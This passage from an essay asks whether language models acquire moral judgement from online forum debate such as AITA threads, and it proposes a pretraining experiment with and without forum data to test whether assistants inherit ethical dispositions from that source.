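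Two of the studies of base models use forum text only as test material. Results on the Reddit comments in the study of moral foundations show that a model can recognise moral themes in online writing, but not where it learned to do so. The AITA cases in ETHICS have the same limitation.

The findings on attention heads further widen the range of possible sources. If models use largely the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a badly designed chair, then product reviews, etiquette guides and arguments about football could all help to form those components. AITA threads may still teach a model which acts people consider wrong and what counts as an excuse, but the general ability to rate conduct as better or worse could probably develop without them.

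Researchers could determine whether assistants inherit ethical dispositions from forum debate by pretraining models with and without it, applying the same two post-training recipes to each, and comparing the resulting assistants as Itzhak and colleagues compared theirs. If the assistants pretrained on forum debate resembled each other more than they resembled the assistants that shared their recipe, the inherited dispositions would come from the forums. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different corpora too expensive for their own study and used existing models.
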